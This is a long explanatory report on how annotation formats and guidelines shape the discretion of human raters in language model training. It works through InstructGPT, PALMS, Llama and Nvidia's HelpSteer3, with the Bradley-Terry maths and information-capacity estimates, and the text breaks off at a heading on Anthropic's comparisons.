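# How annotation format shapes the discretion of human raters in language model training

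## How rater work trains a model, and what discretion means

Companies that build large language models pay people to write, compare, score and correct text, and they train the models on the results. Researchers call these people labelers, annotators, contractors or crowdworkers, and this report uses "rater" for all of them. The annotation format is the form of the rater's task, such as writing an answer, choosing between two answers or giving a score. The company usually also gives raters guidelines, which are written instructions on how to judge or write.

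A rater's discretion is the room that the format and guidelines leave them to decide what counts as a good response. It matters because many questions people ask chatbots have no agreed right answer. A rater choosing the better of two replies about a family quarrel will draw on their own views of families, at least where the guidelines don't cover the case. How much those views affect the model depends on the format and on what the developer does with the rater's answer.

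### The training pipeline

Training starts without raters. In pretraining, a developer adjusts a neural network to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting problem as a mismatch of objectives, because the network captures the statistics of language while a user wants a task done.

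The later stages of training use raters' work, or things that developers derive from it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes what became the standard version. OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and about 40 contractors did the rating.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, raters write full answers to prompts, called demonstrations, and the developer trains the model to reproduce them token by token. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. Chaudhari and colleagues note that the model imitates examples of good answers, such as good summaries, without any explicit criteria for what makes them good.

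Raters then judge answers that the model generates. OpenAI had them rank between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. The developer fits a reward model to these pairs. This is a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number for the response's quality.

Reinforcement learning is the last stage. The language model answers prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm shifts the language model toward answers with higher scores. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its fine-tuned version. No human labels anything at this stage, because the reward model's scores replace the raters' judgments. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

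The step from a rater's choice to a number rests on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The formula uses only the gap, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. During fitting, each recorded choice adds a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave that choice. In the first example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss.

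Over many choices, the gap between the two scores settles at the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A. If three raters in four prefer A, the gap settles near ln 3, about 1.1. If the raters split evenly, it settles at zero, whether they all find the responses equally good or half think A is plainly right and half think it is plainly wrong.

### What discretion is, and what it is not

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) defines "alignment discretion" as the latitude annotators have to decide which AI behavior is better, given the goals and principles of the training. The idea comes from law. Judges apply statutes to cases that no legislator foresaw, and the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Ronald Dworkin disagreed about how much freedom judges have when they do this. Dworkin observed that principles, unlike rules, have weight and need to be balanced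 against one another, which applies easily to annotation. In one of the paper's examples, a user feels tired and cannot concentrate. The principles are to be accurate, to refer people to experts and to reduce anxiety. All three are sensible, and the best reply depends on how the rater ranks them.

Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy between raters and judges has limits. A judge decides a few weighty cases in a system with built-in review, whereas a rater makes many small decisions. A rater who only chooses between two responses records no reasons, and the deployed model can repeat the outcome across millions of conversations. The researchers measured discretion in two public preference datasets and judged it excessive.

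Discussions of how much say raters have tend to blur three things: how many different answers the format permits, whether the rater or the developer sets the standard for a good answer, and how far the rater's judgment changes the finished model's behavior (transmission). Discretion itself depends on the first two. Transmission determines whether anyone outside the annotation project will notice the effects of that discretion.

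*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that varied the instructions raters received while keeping the number of possible answers fixed. Three groups of 20 people labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. One group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful, another had only a short definition of hate speech, and the third applied detailed guidelines. Agreement on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.20 for the first group, 0.15 for the second and 0.78 for the third. The detailed guidelines therefore replaced most of the raters' own standards, while the short definition did nothing to replace them. The sample was modest and nobody trained a chatbot on the labels, but the difference is far too large to be noise.

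On the separate question of who should set the standard, Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, finds three conceptions of the rater's role in the literature, usually presented without any defense. Raters may extend the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time for, so the developer can overrule any label it dislikes. They may supply evidence about facts or what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide the question themselves, as a representative sample of the public. Coyne places InstructGPT under extension, because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and Anthropic's early work under evidence, because its researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Both companies collected relative judgments of model responses, so an outsider could not have told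 from the format alone which conception each company was using.

Transmission can also vary independently of the other two. OpenAI encouraged its InstructGPT raters to mark ties between responses of similar quality, then dropped the ties before fitting the reward model. A rater who thought two pieces of moral advice equally sound could therefore record that view without it affecting the reward model. The same raters scored every response from 1 to 7, but the loss function that Ouyang and colleagues give for the reward model contains only the ranked pairs. Anthropic's early raters used an eight-point scale to mark how strongly they preferred one response. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces such grades to a chosen and a rejected response before training. By contrast, when raters write demonstrations under strict guidelines, the possible answers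 are endless and every token goes into training, but the raters have little say over what a good answer is.

### Every judgment as a choice from a set

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a way to put the formats on one footing. Their subject is robots. A person can show a robot a path, push its arm aside, or switch it off in a panic, and each act reveals something about what the person wants. They propose to treat every such act as a choice from a set of options, the choice set $C$. A grounding function $\psi$ translates each option into robot behavior, and the person picks, roughly, the option whose behavior earns the highest reward $r$:

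$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. The choice is random when $\beta$ is 0, and errors become rare as $\beta$ grows. With two options and $\beta$ equal to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again.

The scheme applies to text if a written response replaces the robot's path. In a comparison, the choice set is the two responses on the screen. In a demonstration, it is every response the rater could have written. In a correction, it is every change the rater could make to the given response. Jeon and colleagues do not include graded ratings; their closest equivalent is reward and punishment, with a choice set of +1 and −1. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) adds ratings, in which the rater pairs a fixed response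 with any number in a given range.

Some of these sets are explicit and others implicit, which affects how much one can infer from a rater's answer. Anyone can inspect the two responses in a comparison, but the options behind a demonstration are only assumed. The formula assumes that the rater weighed every possible answer and wrote roughly the best one. No one weighs every possible answer, and a rater with a quota to meet picks from the few that came to mind. Jeon and colleagues concede that a wrong guess about an implicit set can lead to a worse estimate of the reward. Developers of language models mostly avoid this problem because supervised fine-tuning copies the text and infers no reward from it. Lambert calls it odd that RLHF practitioners so rarely infer rewards from demonstrations.

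The formalism does not specify whose reward $r$ is. Raters choosing from the same set of options apply their own reward if they are free to judge for themselves, and the developer's if they must follow strict guidelines. The size of the choice set limits what a rater can express, but it does not determine whose standard the rater applies.

### How much each format can carry

Picking one of $N$ equally likely options conveys $\log_2 N$ bits of information, so the number of options limits how much a single judgment can convey.

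| Judgment | Possible answers | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two responses | 2 | 1 |
| Score from 1 to 7 | 7 | 2.8 |
| Ranking of four responses | 24 | 4.6 |
| Ranking of nine responses | 362,880 | 18.5 |
| Correction of one token in a 200-token answer | 10 million | 23 |
| Demonstration of 200 tokens | 50,000 to the power 200 | about 3,100 |

The last two rows assume a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so each free choice of a token is worth 15.6 bits. All the figures are upper bounds. If an observer could predict a rater's choice between two responses with 90% confidence, that choice would convey only about 0.47 bits on average. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs but only 18.5 bits, because anyone who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from such rankings together as if they were separate observations, the reward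 model overfitted in a single pass through the data.

Real demonstrations are often shorter than 200 tokens. Those for InstructGPT averaged 88 tokens on prompts from customers and 38 on prompts the contractors wrote. Together, including those held back for validation, they still come to some 620,000 tokens, with a ceiling of nearly 10 million bits. The rankings, also including validation data, covered about 51,000 prompts, over three times as many as the demonstrations, but their ceiling is between 0.23 and 0.94 million bits. *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares the training methods themselves in a similar way. Supervised learning can absorb information in proportion to the number of tokens, whereas the usual kind of reinforcement learning absorbs roughly one bit per answer.

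Grammar accounts for most of a demonstration's 3,100 bits, so a demonstration does not hold three thousand times as much of the rater's values as a comparison does. Partway through an English sentence, few of the 50,000 tokens can come next. If, say, eight were plausible at each step, the ceiling would fall from 3,100 bits to 600. The task narrows the choice further, because a question about a loan needs an answer about the loan. Much of the remaining choice is between wordings, such as "perhaps" and "maybe". The rater's values show in the position the answer takes, the conditions it attaches, and whose interests it mentions first. If a careful reader could sort the answers to a moral question into 32 distinct positions, the choice among them would carry 5 bits.

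A comparison may waste less. The rater's single bit is entirely about values if the two responses differ only in the advice they give, but not at all if they differ only in spelling. Whoever assembles the pair therefore determines how much the rater's choice can reflect values. This seems a stronger objection to comparisons than their low capacity, though *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) reasonably calls them a very limited way to give feedback.

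The larger choice set does not always teach more about the reward, either. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative feedback early on, when little was known, while comparisons were more useful later, for fine adjustment. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports that adding a single demonstration to 15 comparisons clearly improved what simulated robots learned. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes a simple environment in which changing a few settings changes which of the two formats is more informative. These are small artificial worlds with a known reward, so the results help explain how the formats work in principle but provide hardly any evidence about human values.

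Feedback that carries few bits can also improve a model a great deal. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the puzzle that reinforcement learning works so well with language models even though each answer, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, gets only one number, often pass or fail. InstructGPT's raters, for example, preferred the model after reinforcement learning on low-capacity rankings to the model that had only imitated demonstrations. One reason is that the reward model applies what it learned from each comparison to thousands of responses that no rater read.

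### One question in four formats

Suppose a user asks, "Should I lend money to my brother, who gambles?" and the model produces two responses. Response A advises against the loan and suggests a gambling helpline. Response B advises lending a sum the user can afford to lose, with a repayment date. Two raters read the responses, one who values family loyalty and one who values prudence.

In a comparison, the loyal rater picks B and the prudent rater picks A, and neither can express anything more. The loyal rater may believe that both responses miss the point, and that a brother in debt needs someone to go with him to his creditors. But the record shows only a preference for B, just as it would if the rater had liked B for being shorter.

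With a seven-point score for each response, the loyal rater might give A a 2 and B a 4, and the prudent rater might give A a 6 and B a 3. The loyal rater can now show that even the better response is mediocre, though the scores still don't show what is missing.

Raters can add the missing idea when they correct a response. Starting from response A, the loyal rater can replace the refusal with advice to pay the brother's rent directly and go with him to his first support meeting. The prudent rater can keep the refusal and add a warning against guaranteeing any of the brother's debts. But both start from response A's assumption that the gambling is the problem to solve first, and a rater in a hurry will probably not change that assumption.

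A rater who writes a demonstration decides how to frame the answer. The loyal rater can begin with what siblings owe each other and treat the money as the smaller loss. The prudent rater can begin with the user's own rent and savings, explain that a loan may pay for the next bet, and suggest a kind way to refuse. Either can ask what the money is for instead of giving a verdict. However, raters are limited to answers they can think of and are able to write.

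Guidelines can narrow all of these. OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluation of InstructGPT counted bad real-world advice as a harm and usually put avoiding harm above being helpful, with extra caution in "high stakes" domains such as loan applications and therapy. Raters recorded separately whether a response expressed a moral judgment. The loyal rater might feel bound by these instructions to mark response B down. But the instructions mention loan applications, not loans between brothers, and they end by telling raters to use their best judgment, which leaves much of the decision to the rater. Such prompts were a small part of the work. Raters marked 1.1% of the ranking prompts used for training as requests for moral judgment and 7.7% as requests for opinionated content.

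The format also affects what happens when raters disagree. Suppose three in four prefer the prudent answer, A, to the one that advises the loan, B. If they write demonstrations, a model that imitates them perfectly will advise the loan about a quarter of the time. If they compare A with B, A's reward settles about 1.1 above B's, and reinforcement learning then trains the model toward the higher score. Ouyang and colleagues gave the penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model a weight of 0.02. Leaving other terms aside, the model that best satisfies this objective multiplies the original odds of giving A over B by $e^{1.1/0.02}$, or $e^{55}$. A real training run may not get anywhere near that point, but it moves the model in that direction, and a model that reached it would give almost every user who asks about a gambling brother the answer most raters preferred.

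## Writing and rewriting answers: the InstructGPT contractors and their successors

OpenAI could not train the first InstructGPT model on customers' instructions, because customers rarely sent instructions to a model that only continued text. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had the contractors write prompts as well as answers. Contractors wrote 11,295 (89%) of the 12,725 training prompts that came with demonstrations, and customers supplied the rest.

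Some of the contractors' prompts were arbitrary tasks, and others were based on uses that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. Many were templates that combined an instruction, such as labeling the sentiment of a tweet, with several worked examples. OpenAI could make several training items from one template by changing which examples the model saw and which one it had to answer, so the dataset contains fewer separately written prompts than its size suggests.

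### What a writer decides

One sample prompt in the InstructGPT paper asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. The person writing the answer chooses all five ideas, which one comes first, whether the job or the employee has to change, and whether to sound like a friend or a consultant. Someone ranking finished lists can reward the suggestion to resign only if a model has made it. Another sample prompt asks who was the best human who ever lived. The writer can name a prophet or a scientist, explain that the answer depends on the standard, or decline to answer.

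The writers of most demonstrations had far less room than this. The median answer was 18 tokens long for contractors' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts, and a quarter of the answers to contractors' prompts had 9 tokens or fewer. In more than a quarter of the training prompts, the answer had to come from text supplied with the question. Contractors labeled 8.6% of the prompts as requests for opinionated content, 0.9% as sensitive and 0.3% as requests for moral judgment. OpenAI changed its labels during the project, so not every prompt has every label. If these shares hold for the whole set, they come to roughly 1,100, 115 and 40 prompts.

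### How OpenAI narrowed the writers' latitude

OpenAI began limiting this freedom before it hired anyone. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model responses and wrote answers to a few delicate prompts. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and graded the written answers from 1 to 7. They looked for about 75% agreement and an average grade of 6, but they treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final selection subjectively. Candidates also listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this because it wanted a team that collectively covered many areas but could not legally hire by demographic group.

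A contractor who passes such a test can follow their own judgment and still write roughly what the researchers wanted, so anyone who reads only the guidelines will underestimate the company's control. But it is hard to tell how much the screening achieved. A second group, hired by OpenAI without a test, agreed with one another on rankings 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened team. Agreement on rankings is also weak evidence of how similarly contractors write, since two people can prefer the same response and still write very different ones.

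The instructions mattered most for refusals. While contractors were producing training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but it reversed that order for its final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues explain that teaching a model to refuse involved design decisions they wanted to postpone. Acceptable risk differs between applications, and a model might also learn to refuse innocent requests. The writers could in principle decline a request, but their instructions favored answering it.

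Meta's instructions for its own chat model set the opposite priority. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta asked its writers to put harmlessness above informativeness and helpfulness whenever a prompt could lead to a problematic response, and gave them categories and examples of what to avoid. Both projects used the same format, in which a writer could type anything. Yet a writer with the same views would have answered a borderline request for OpenAI and probably refused it for Meta.

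When the instructions didn't cover a case, OpenAI's contractors asked about it in a shared chat room, where the researchers answered. An answer to one contractor could then guide the others. OpenAI kept the team small partly to make this close contact possible.

Nineteen contractors, about half the team, answered a voluntary, anonymous survey about themselves. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% and Americans 17%. About three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly 90% had a university degree. All 19 agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. With so few replies, each person accounts for about five percentage points, and because the survey was anonymous, nobody can match a contractor's background to the demonstrations they wrote. The figures still show that the writers were not a cross-section of any public, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge.

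### What remains of the demonstrations after later training

Demonstrations shape the finished model mainly by determining the material used in later stages of training. Most of the responses that contractors ranked came from models that OpenAI had fine-tuned on demonstrations. If no demonstration had taught the model to answer a question about careers by criticizing the employer, contractors would seldom have seen that answer in a ranking, even if they would have liked it. Even the customers' prompts depended partly on the demonstrations, because customers had typed them into an earlier InstructGPT model that OpenAI had trained on demonstrations alone.

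The penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model also preserves some of the demonstrations' influence. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, reinforcement learning trains the model to raise

$$r(x,y) - 0.02\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ is the probability that the model in training gives the response, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives it. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives a certain answer once in a thousand attempts and reinforcement learning raises that to every second attempt. The penalty on that answer is 0.02 × ln 500, or about 0.12. In the example of the gambling brother, the answer most raters preferred had a reward advantage of about 1.1, so a penalty of this size would hardly slow it down. It holds back large changes that bring little reward. Reinforcement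 learning also works only on answers that the model actually produces, and this probably protects the demonstrations' influence more than the penalty does.

OpenAI also shifted the reward model's scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero, so a positive score means that the reward model rates a response above the average demonstration. The shift doesn't transmit the writers' values, because only the differences between scores affect training.

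Contractors' judgments of continuations of prompts from a toxicity benchmark give some evidence of how much the later stages changed the model. The contractors found the model trained only on demonstrations the least toxic of all, but they also liked its continuations least. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it wrote very short or degenerate text. Training on so many brief demonstrations may have contributed to this.

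### Eighty answers that changed a model's positions

An earlier OpenAI experiment suggests that even forty moral questions among almost 13,000 prompts can be enough to matter. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 on 80 questions with written answers of 40 to 340 words each. Seventy covered broad subjects such as history, science and government policy, and only ten addressed the sensitive topics on which the model had done badly.

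The researchers chose the values by writing a position on each of eight topics, for example that beauty is subjective, or that the model should not diagnose illnesses. They then outlined answers to the ten sensitive questions and hired a professional writer to complete them. The writer still had some discretion. For the question "My spouse hit me. How do I cover the scar?" the outline said to refer the asker to a licensed medical professional and not to encourage alternative treatments. The finished answer instead addresses the person's safety and gives the number of a domestic violence hotline, without mentioning the scar or a doctor. This agrees with the researchers' position on abuse, but their outline treated the question only as a medical one, so someone had to notice that it was about abuse.

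To test the result, Solaiman and Dennison asked the models five new questions on each topic and collected three answers to each. Human evaluators, who did not know which model had written an answer, rated how well it fit the position on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, follow.

| Topic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behavior | 2.55 | 4.35 |
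| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Abuse, violence and threat | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close counterpart among the 80 training questions, so the model was not just repeating answers it had seen. The effect grew with model size, and most measures of general ability changed by no more than one percentage point. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that the training answers drew out views already present in the text GPT-3 had learned from. If so, a small set of answers can select among positions a model has absorbed, but may fail to draw out those that are rare in its training text.

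The researchers also trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, and these did worse. Those passages contained no questions and answers, so part of the difference may come from learning to answer a question at all, which GPT-3 did unreliably. The pattern of gains also makes it doubtful that the model acquired convictions. The largest gain came on the topic where the approved position was that standards are subjective. When asked who the most beautiful person is, the retrained model began, "It depends on who you ask," a manner that a model can pick up from a few examples. On terrorism, where the approved position was plain opposition, the score barely moved.

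Even with these reservations, the experiment makes the thousand or so opinion prompts in InstructGPT's demonstrations look more important. It does not show that those demonstrations had a comparable effect, because Solaiman and Dennison's answers all pushed in the same direction, while InstructGPT's came from about 40 people whose different views could partly cancel out. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) concludes that the values of the engineers, the dataset's writers and the evaluators all deserve scrutiny when a developer uses this method.

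### Editing the model's draft

Solaiman and Dennison's appendix also contains instructions for rewriting an existing answer to make it "encyclopedic", with no first person, anecdotes or subjectivity. Such editing is a constrained form of demonstration, because the rater can still type anything but starts from a draft in which the structure, the tone and usually the recommendation are already set.

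*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta let annotators edit a response after picking it as the better of two, so some prompts had an edited, a chosen and a rejected response, ranked in that order. When Meta taught the model to use tools such as a search engine, annotators compared two messages at each step of a conversation and edited one only if both had major problems. The conversation then continued from the chosen or edited message, so an edit affected every later step. Meta had first fine-tuned the model on synthetic data from earlier versions of Llama 3 so that annotators would have fewer edits to make. This saved labor, but it also meant that more of the earlier models' wording passed into the new data unless an annotator objected.

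For Nvidia's *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had one group of people write a short critique of each response and a second group, the editors, revise the response to address the critiques. Editors also had to summarize their changes. A language model then compared each summary with the critiques, and the researchers dropped any critique the editor seemed to have ignored. More than 7,000 people in over 80 countries took part, and the data for training an editing model contain 14,461 revised responses.

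Many early editors disagreed with the critiques and instead changed what they thought needed changing. Nvidia called these "bad edits" and had the tasks redone, but kept the bad edits as negative examples. Using 3,274 responses, it trained a reward model to prefer an edit that followed the critiques over both a bad edit and the unedited response.

In one example, a critic complained that some points in a response about destination weddings were generic, such as the one about unique experiences. The good edit removed that point and changed nothing else. The bad edit also cut a paragraph on the local economy and added that many couples marry legally at home and hold a symbolic ceremony abroad to avoid paperwork. This addition counted as a fault because no critic had asked for it, though a couple planning a wedding might well have found it the most useful sentence in the answer.

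When Nvidia's researchers inspected a sample of the disagreements between critics and editors, the critics were right much more often. The researchers attributed this to incentives, because an editor who admits that a response has a serious problem has to fix it, while a critic only has to mention it. Bad edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened them by 33, which fits this explanation because deleting text is easier than writing it.

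This is also the best evidence that a draft anchors the rater, though raters seem to keep the draft's text as much to save effort as because it persuades them. Outside programming tasks, edited responses differed from the originals by fewer than 100 characters on average. A model that Nvidia trained only to imitate the edits returned about 30% of responses unchanged. The researchers think it learned to copy by default because human editors keep most of the opening text.

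Length is a crude measure, however. The changes in length had a standard deviation of about 760 characters on general prompts, so some editors clearly rewrote a great deal. A small edit can also reverse a piece of advice by inserting the word "not". Nvidia had also excluded responses that most critics found unhelpful, because they would have needed rewriting from scratch. This removed the cases in which editors would have had most reason to abandon the draft. A direct test would give some raters a draft and others a blank page, and compare the positions they take.

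### Critiques: the rater explains and a model rewrites

In Nvidia's project, the critics had more influence over the standard than the editors who did the writing. Each critique was 2 to 10 sentences long and could raise any problem the critic noticed. Nvidia collected critiques from three to five people per response but kept only the three whose overall verdicts were closest, reasoning that outliers tended to be mistaken. This filter works well for errors of fact, but on questions of values it removes the minority view before an editor sees it. For general prompts, 57% of the critics were in the United States and 17% in Britain, while 44% of the editors were in Mexico.

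In more recent work, a model does the rewriting. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked annotators to highlight passages they liked or disliked and to tick reasons from a list. A small Llama model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Each pair of consecutive versions was used for training, with the later version treated as preferred. The annotators decided where the text was wrong and why, and the model chose the new words.

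The dataset had only 277 responses and 1,303 disliked passages, but the model trained on it did better in human judgments, with an Elo rating (a score calculated from head-to-head contests) of 1,634, compared with 1,465 for a model trained on ordinary choices between two responses. On the usual scale, that gap means winning about 73% of the time, though its margin of error is wide and nearly reaches zero. The extra training pairs do not explain the advantage, since a version trained on only as many pairs as the other methods scored 1,620. Annotators took just 9% longer than they did for a plain comparison, probably because they had to read both long responses closely in either case.

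These ratings measure quality, and CH-Wang and colleagues did not test whether they also reflected annotators' values, though the format seems to leave plenty of room for that. Annotators agreed moderately on which response was better, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, but hardly at all on which passages to mark. The researchers point out that this may not be disagreement, because annotators did not have to mark every fault and might have endorsed one another's marks. Annotators still had discretion over which faults to mark, and each one they marked produced its own training example.

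Developers can also use critiques to train the models that judge responses. A generative reward model writes an assessment of two responses before naming the better one, and developers usually reward it only for naming the right one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that such models often make the right choice for poor reasons. On Nvidia's data, 26% of the correct choices by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came with a flawed critique, as did 44% of those by a smaller specialized model. The researchers therefore added a reward for making the same main points as the human critic, and accuracy improved.

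This method uses a rater's reasons in training, along with the verdict. In one of the paper's illustrations, a human critic objects that a message's cheerfulness dismisses the feelings of its recipient, a friend who has lost a job. A preference alone would not have recorded this view about how to treat people in distress. However, the method identifies a flawed critique by its lack of overlap with the human one, so a model that gives a different but equally good reason can lose the extra reward.

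Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, spread a limited supply of critiques further still. They started with 12,000 examples that had human critiques and used a language model to turn each critique into a list of key points. They then trained a second model to produce such lists without a critique, and applied it to 48,000 examples that had only a preference. The formula $2m/(2m+u+2e)$ scores an assessment against a list, where $m$ is the number of points matched, $u$ the number missing and $e$ the number wrong. An assessment that covers three points correctly, omits one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. The method improved results on all seven benchmarks they tried. A critic's concerns, paraphrased by two models, can therefore affect the grading of responses that no critic discussed.

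### When raters write with a chatbot

All of this assumes that raters write the answers they submit. A rater with a quota to fill can ask a chatbot for answers instead, and the demonstrations then pass on the chatbot's values under a human label. The rater's discretion shrinks to accepting the chatbot's answer or asking for another. Demonstrations are more vulnerable to this than comparisons, because the chatbot's whole text goes into training rather than a single choice between two responses.

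The objection barely applies to the contractors' original demonstrations for InstructGPT, because OpenAI used them to train a model that it released in early 2021, well before ChatGPT existed. It applies much more to later projects. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia prohibited their annotators from using language models, and both companies that supplied the annotators took steps to enforce the rule. The ban shows that Nvidia took the risk seriously, but it isn't evidence of how many annotators complied.

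It also offers only limited protection. Nvidia's editors were not allowed to consult a language model, but every text they edited came from one. An editor who followed the rule and fixed only what the critics had mentioned left the rest of the model's answer in place, including any values that no critic had noticed.

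## Choosing the better response: OpenAI's detailed guidelines and Anthropic's open question

In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a description of training an assistant on raters' comparisons of model responses. OpenAI gave its raters written rules for weighing helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness against one another. Anthropic asked its raters which reply was better and left most of the interpretation to them. Because the annotation format was nearly the same, the two projects are fairly close to a natural experiment on the effect of guidelines, though the companies also chose their raters differently and used different sources of prompts.

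### Ranking four to nine responses

OpenAI's raters judged the responses to each prompt in two steps. They first read the responses one at a time and gave each an overall score from 1 to 7. They also answered yes-or-no questions about whether each response failed to follow the instruction, would be inappropriate for a customer assistant, contained violence, denigrated a protected class, gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgment. The raters then saw all the responses together and ranked them from best to worst, with ties allowed.

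Customers wrote 80% of the prompts used to train the reward model. The raters had to infer what each customer wanted without seeing where the response would appear, and OpenAI told them to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater's guess could differ from what the customer meant. Even a rater who wanted only to serve the user therefore had some discretion in deciding what the user wanted.

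An earlier version of the form asked whether a response was "potentially harmful". OpenAI replaced this question with ones about specific kinds of content because answering it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. Two raters are more likely to agree that a story contains violence than that it could do harm. But the reward model learned only from the rankings, so the narrower questions made the company's records more consistent without directly constraining what the model learned.

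OpenAI's rankings yield between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties. Dropping the ties wastes some of the raters' work and can also train the reward model to strongly favor a response that only a minority of raters preferred. Suppose 100 raters compare two pieces of moral advice, and 60 call it a tie, 30 prefer A and 10 prefer B. Without the ties, A wins three to one, which again puts its reward about 1.1 above B's. If each tie counted as half a vote for each side, A would win by only 60 to 40 and the gap would be about 0.4. Most of OpenAI's comparisons had only one rater, to save money, so nobody could have counted votes on any one of those prompts, but the same distortion can arise across many similar prompts.

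### What OpenAI's rules settled

The published rules come from the final evaluation and define each of the three criteria with examples. A helpful response answers the question the user meant to ask and does not assume that "the president" is the American one. A truthful response to "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" corrects the premise instead of calling the matter unclear. A harmless response avoids physical, psychological and social harm to people and damage to property, the environment and important institutions.

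Raters usually had to put truth and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, with one exception. They could favor a much more helpful response if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the task was outside the high-stakes domains. If two responses were about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, raters had to judge which was more likely to harm the end user, or mark a tie if the task did not make this clear. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that raters ask which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

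These rules rank the criteria more clearly than they define them. Two raters can both put harmlessness first and still disagree about whether advice to leave a marriage harms the person who asked. OpenAI also gave no scale for judging what counts as "much more helpful" or "slightly less truthful." The question about the customer assistant leaves even more to raters' own taste, though the assistant's role favors politeness and caution.

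The reward model didn't learn from these rules, because the helpfulness-first instructions for demonstrations also applied to the rankings used in training. OpenAI revised those instructions repeatedly during the project. The finished model usually followed harmful instructions. When instructed to be maximally biased, for example, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to their choice to let the model comply, so it shouldn't be read as a sign that the raters themselves were indifferent to harm.

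OpenAI's instruction to reward epistemic humility, meaning an honest admission of uncertainty, may have had a more visible effect. The trained model hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed several factors. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that raters rewarded hedging and that the reward model learned to do the same. They did not test this by training a second model without the instruction, but one line in the guidelines plausibly changed answers on subjects that the guidelines never mentioned.

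It is harder to establish how alike the raters' judgments were. The contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, the same rate as researchers in an earlier OpenAI project on summaries. Ouyang and colleagues also divided the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four, and tested them on the group left out. The models predicted 69.6% of that group's choices, compared with 72.4% for raters whose choices they had learned from. The small gap suggests that most of what a reward model could learn was common to all the groups. However, this test would not detect a view held by one or two people in every group, because no group would differ much from the others.

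### Choosing between two replies at Anthropic

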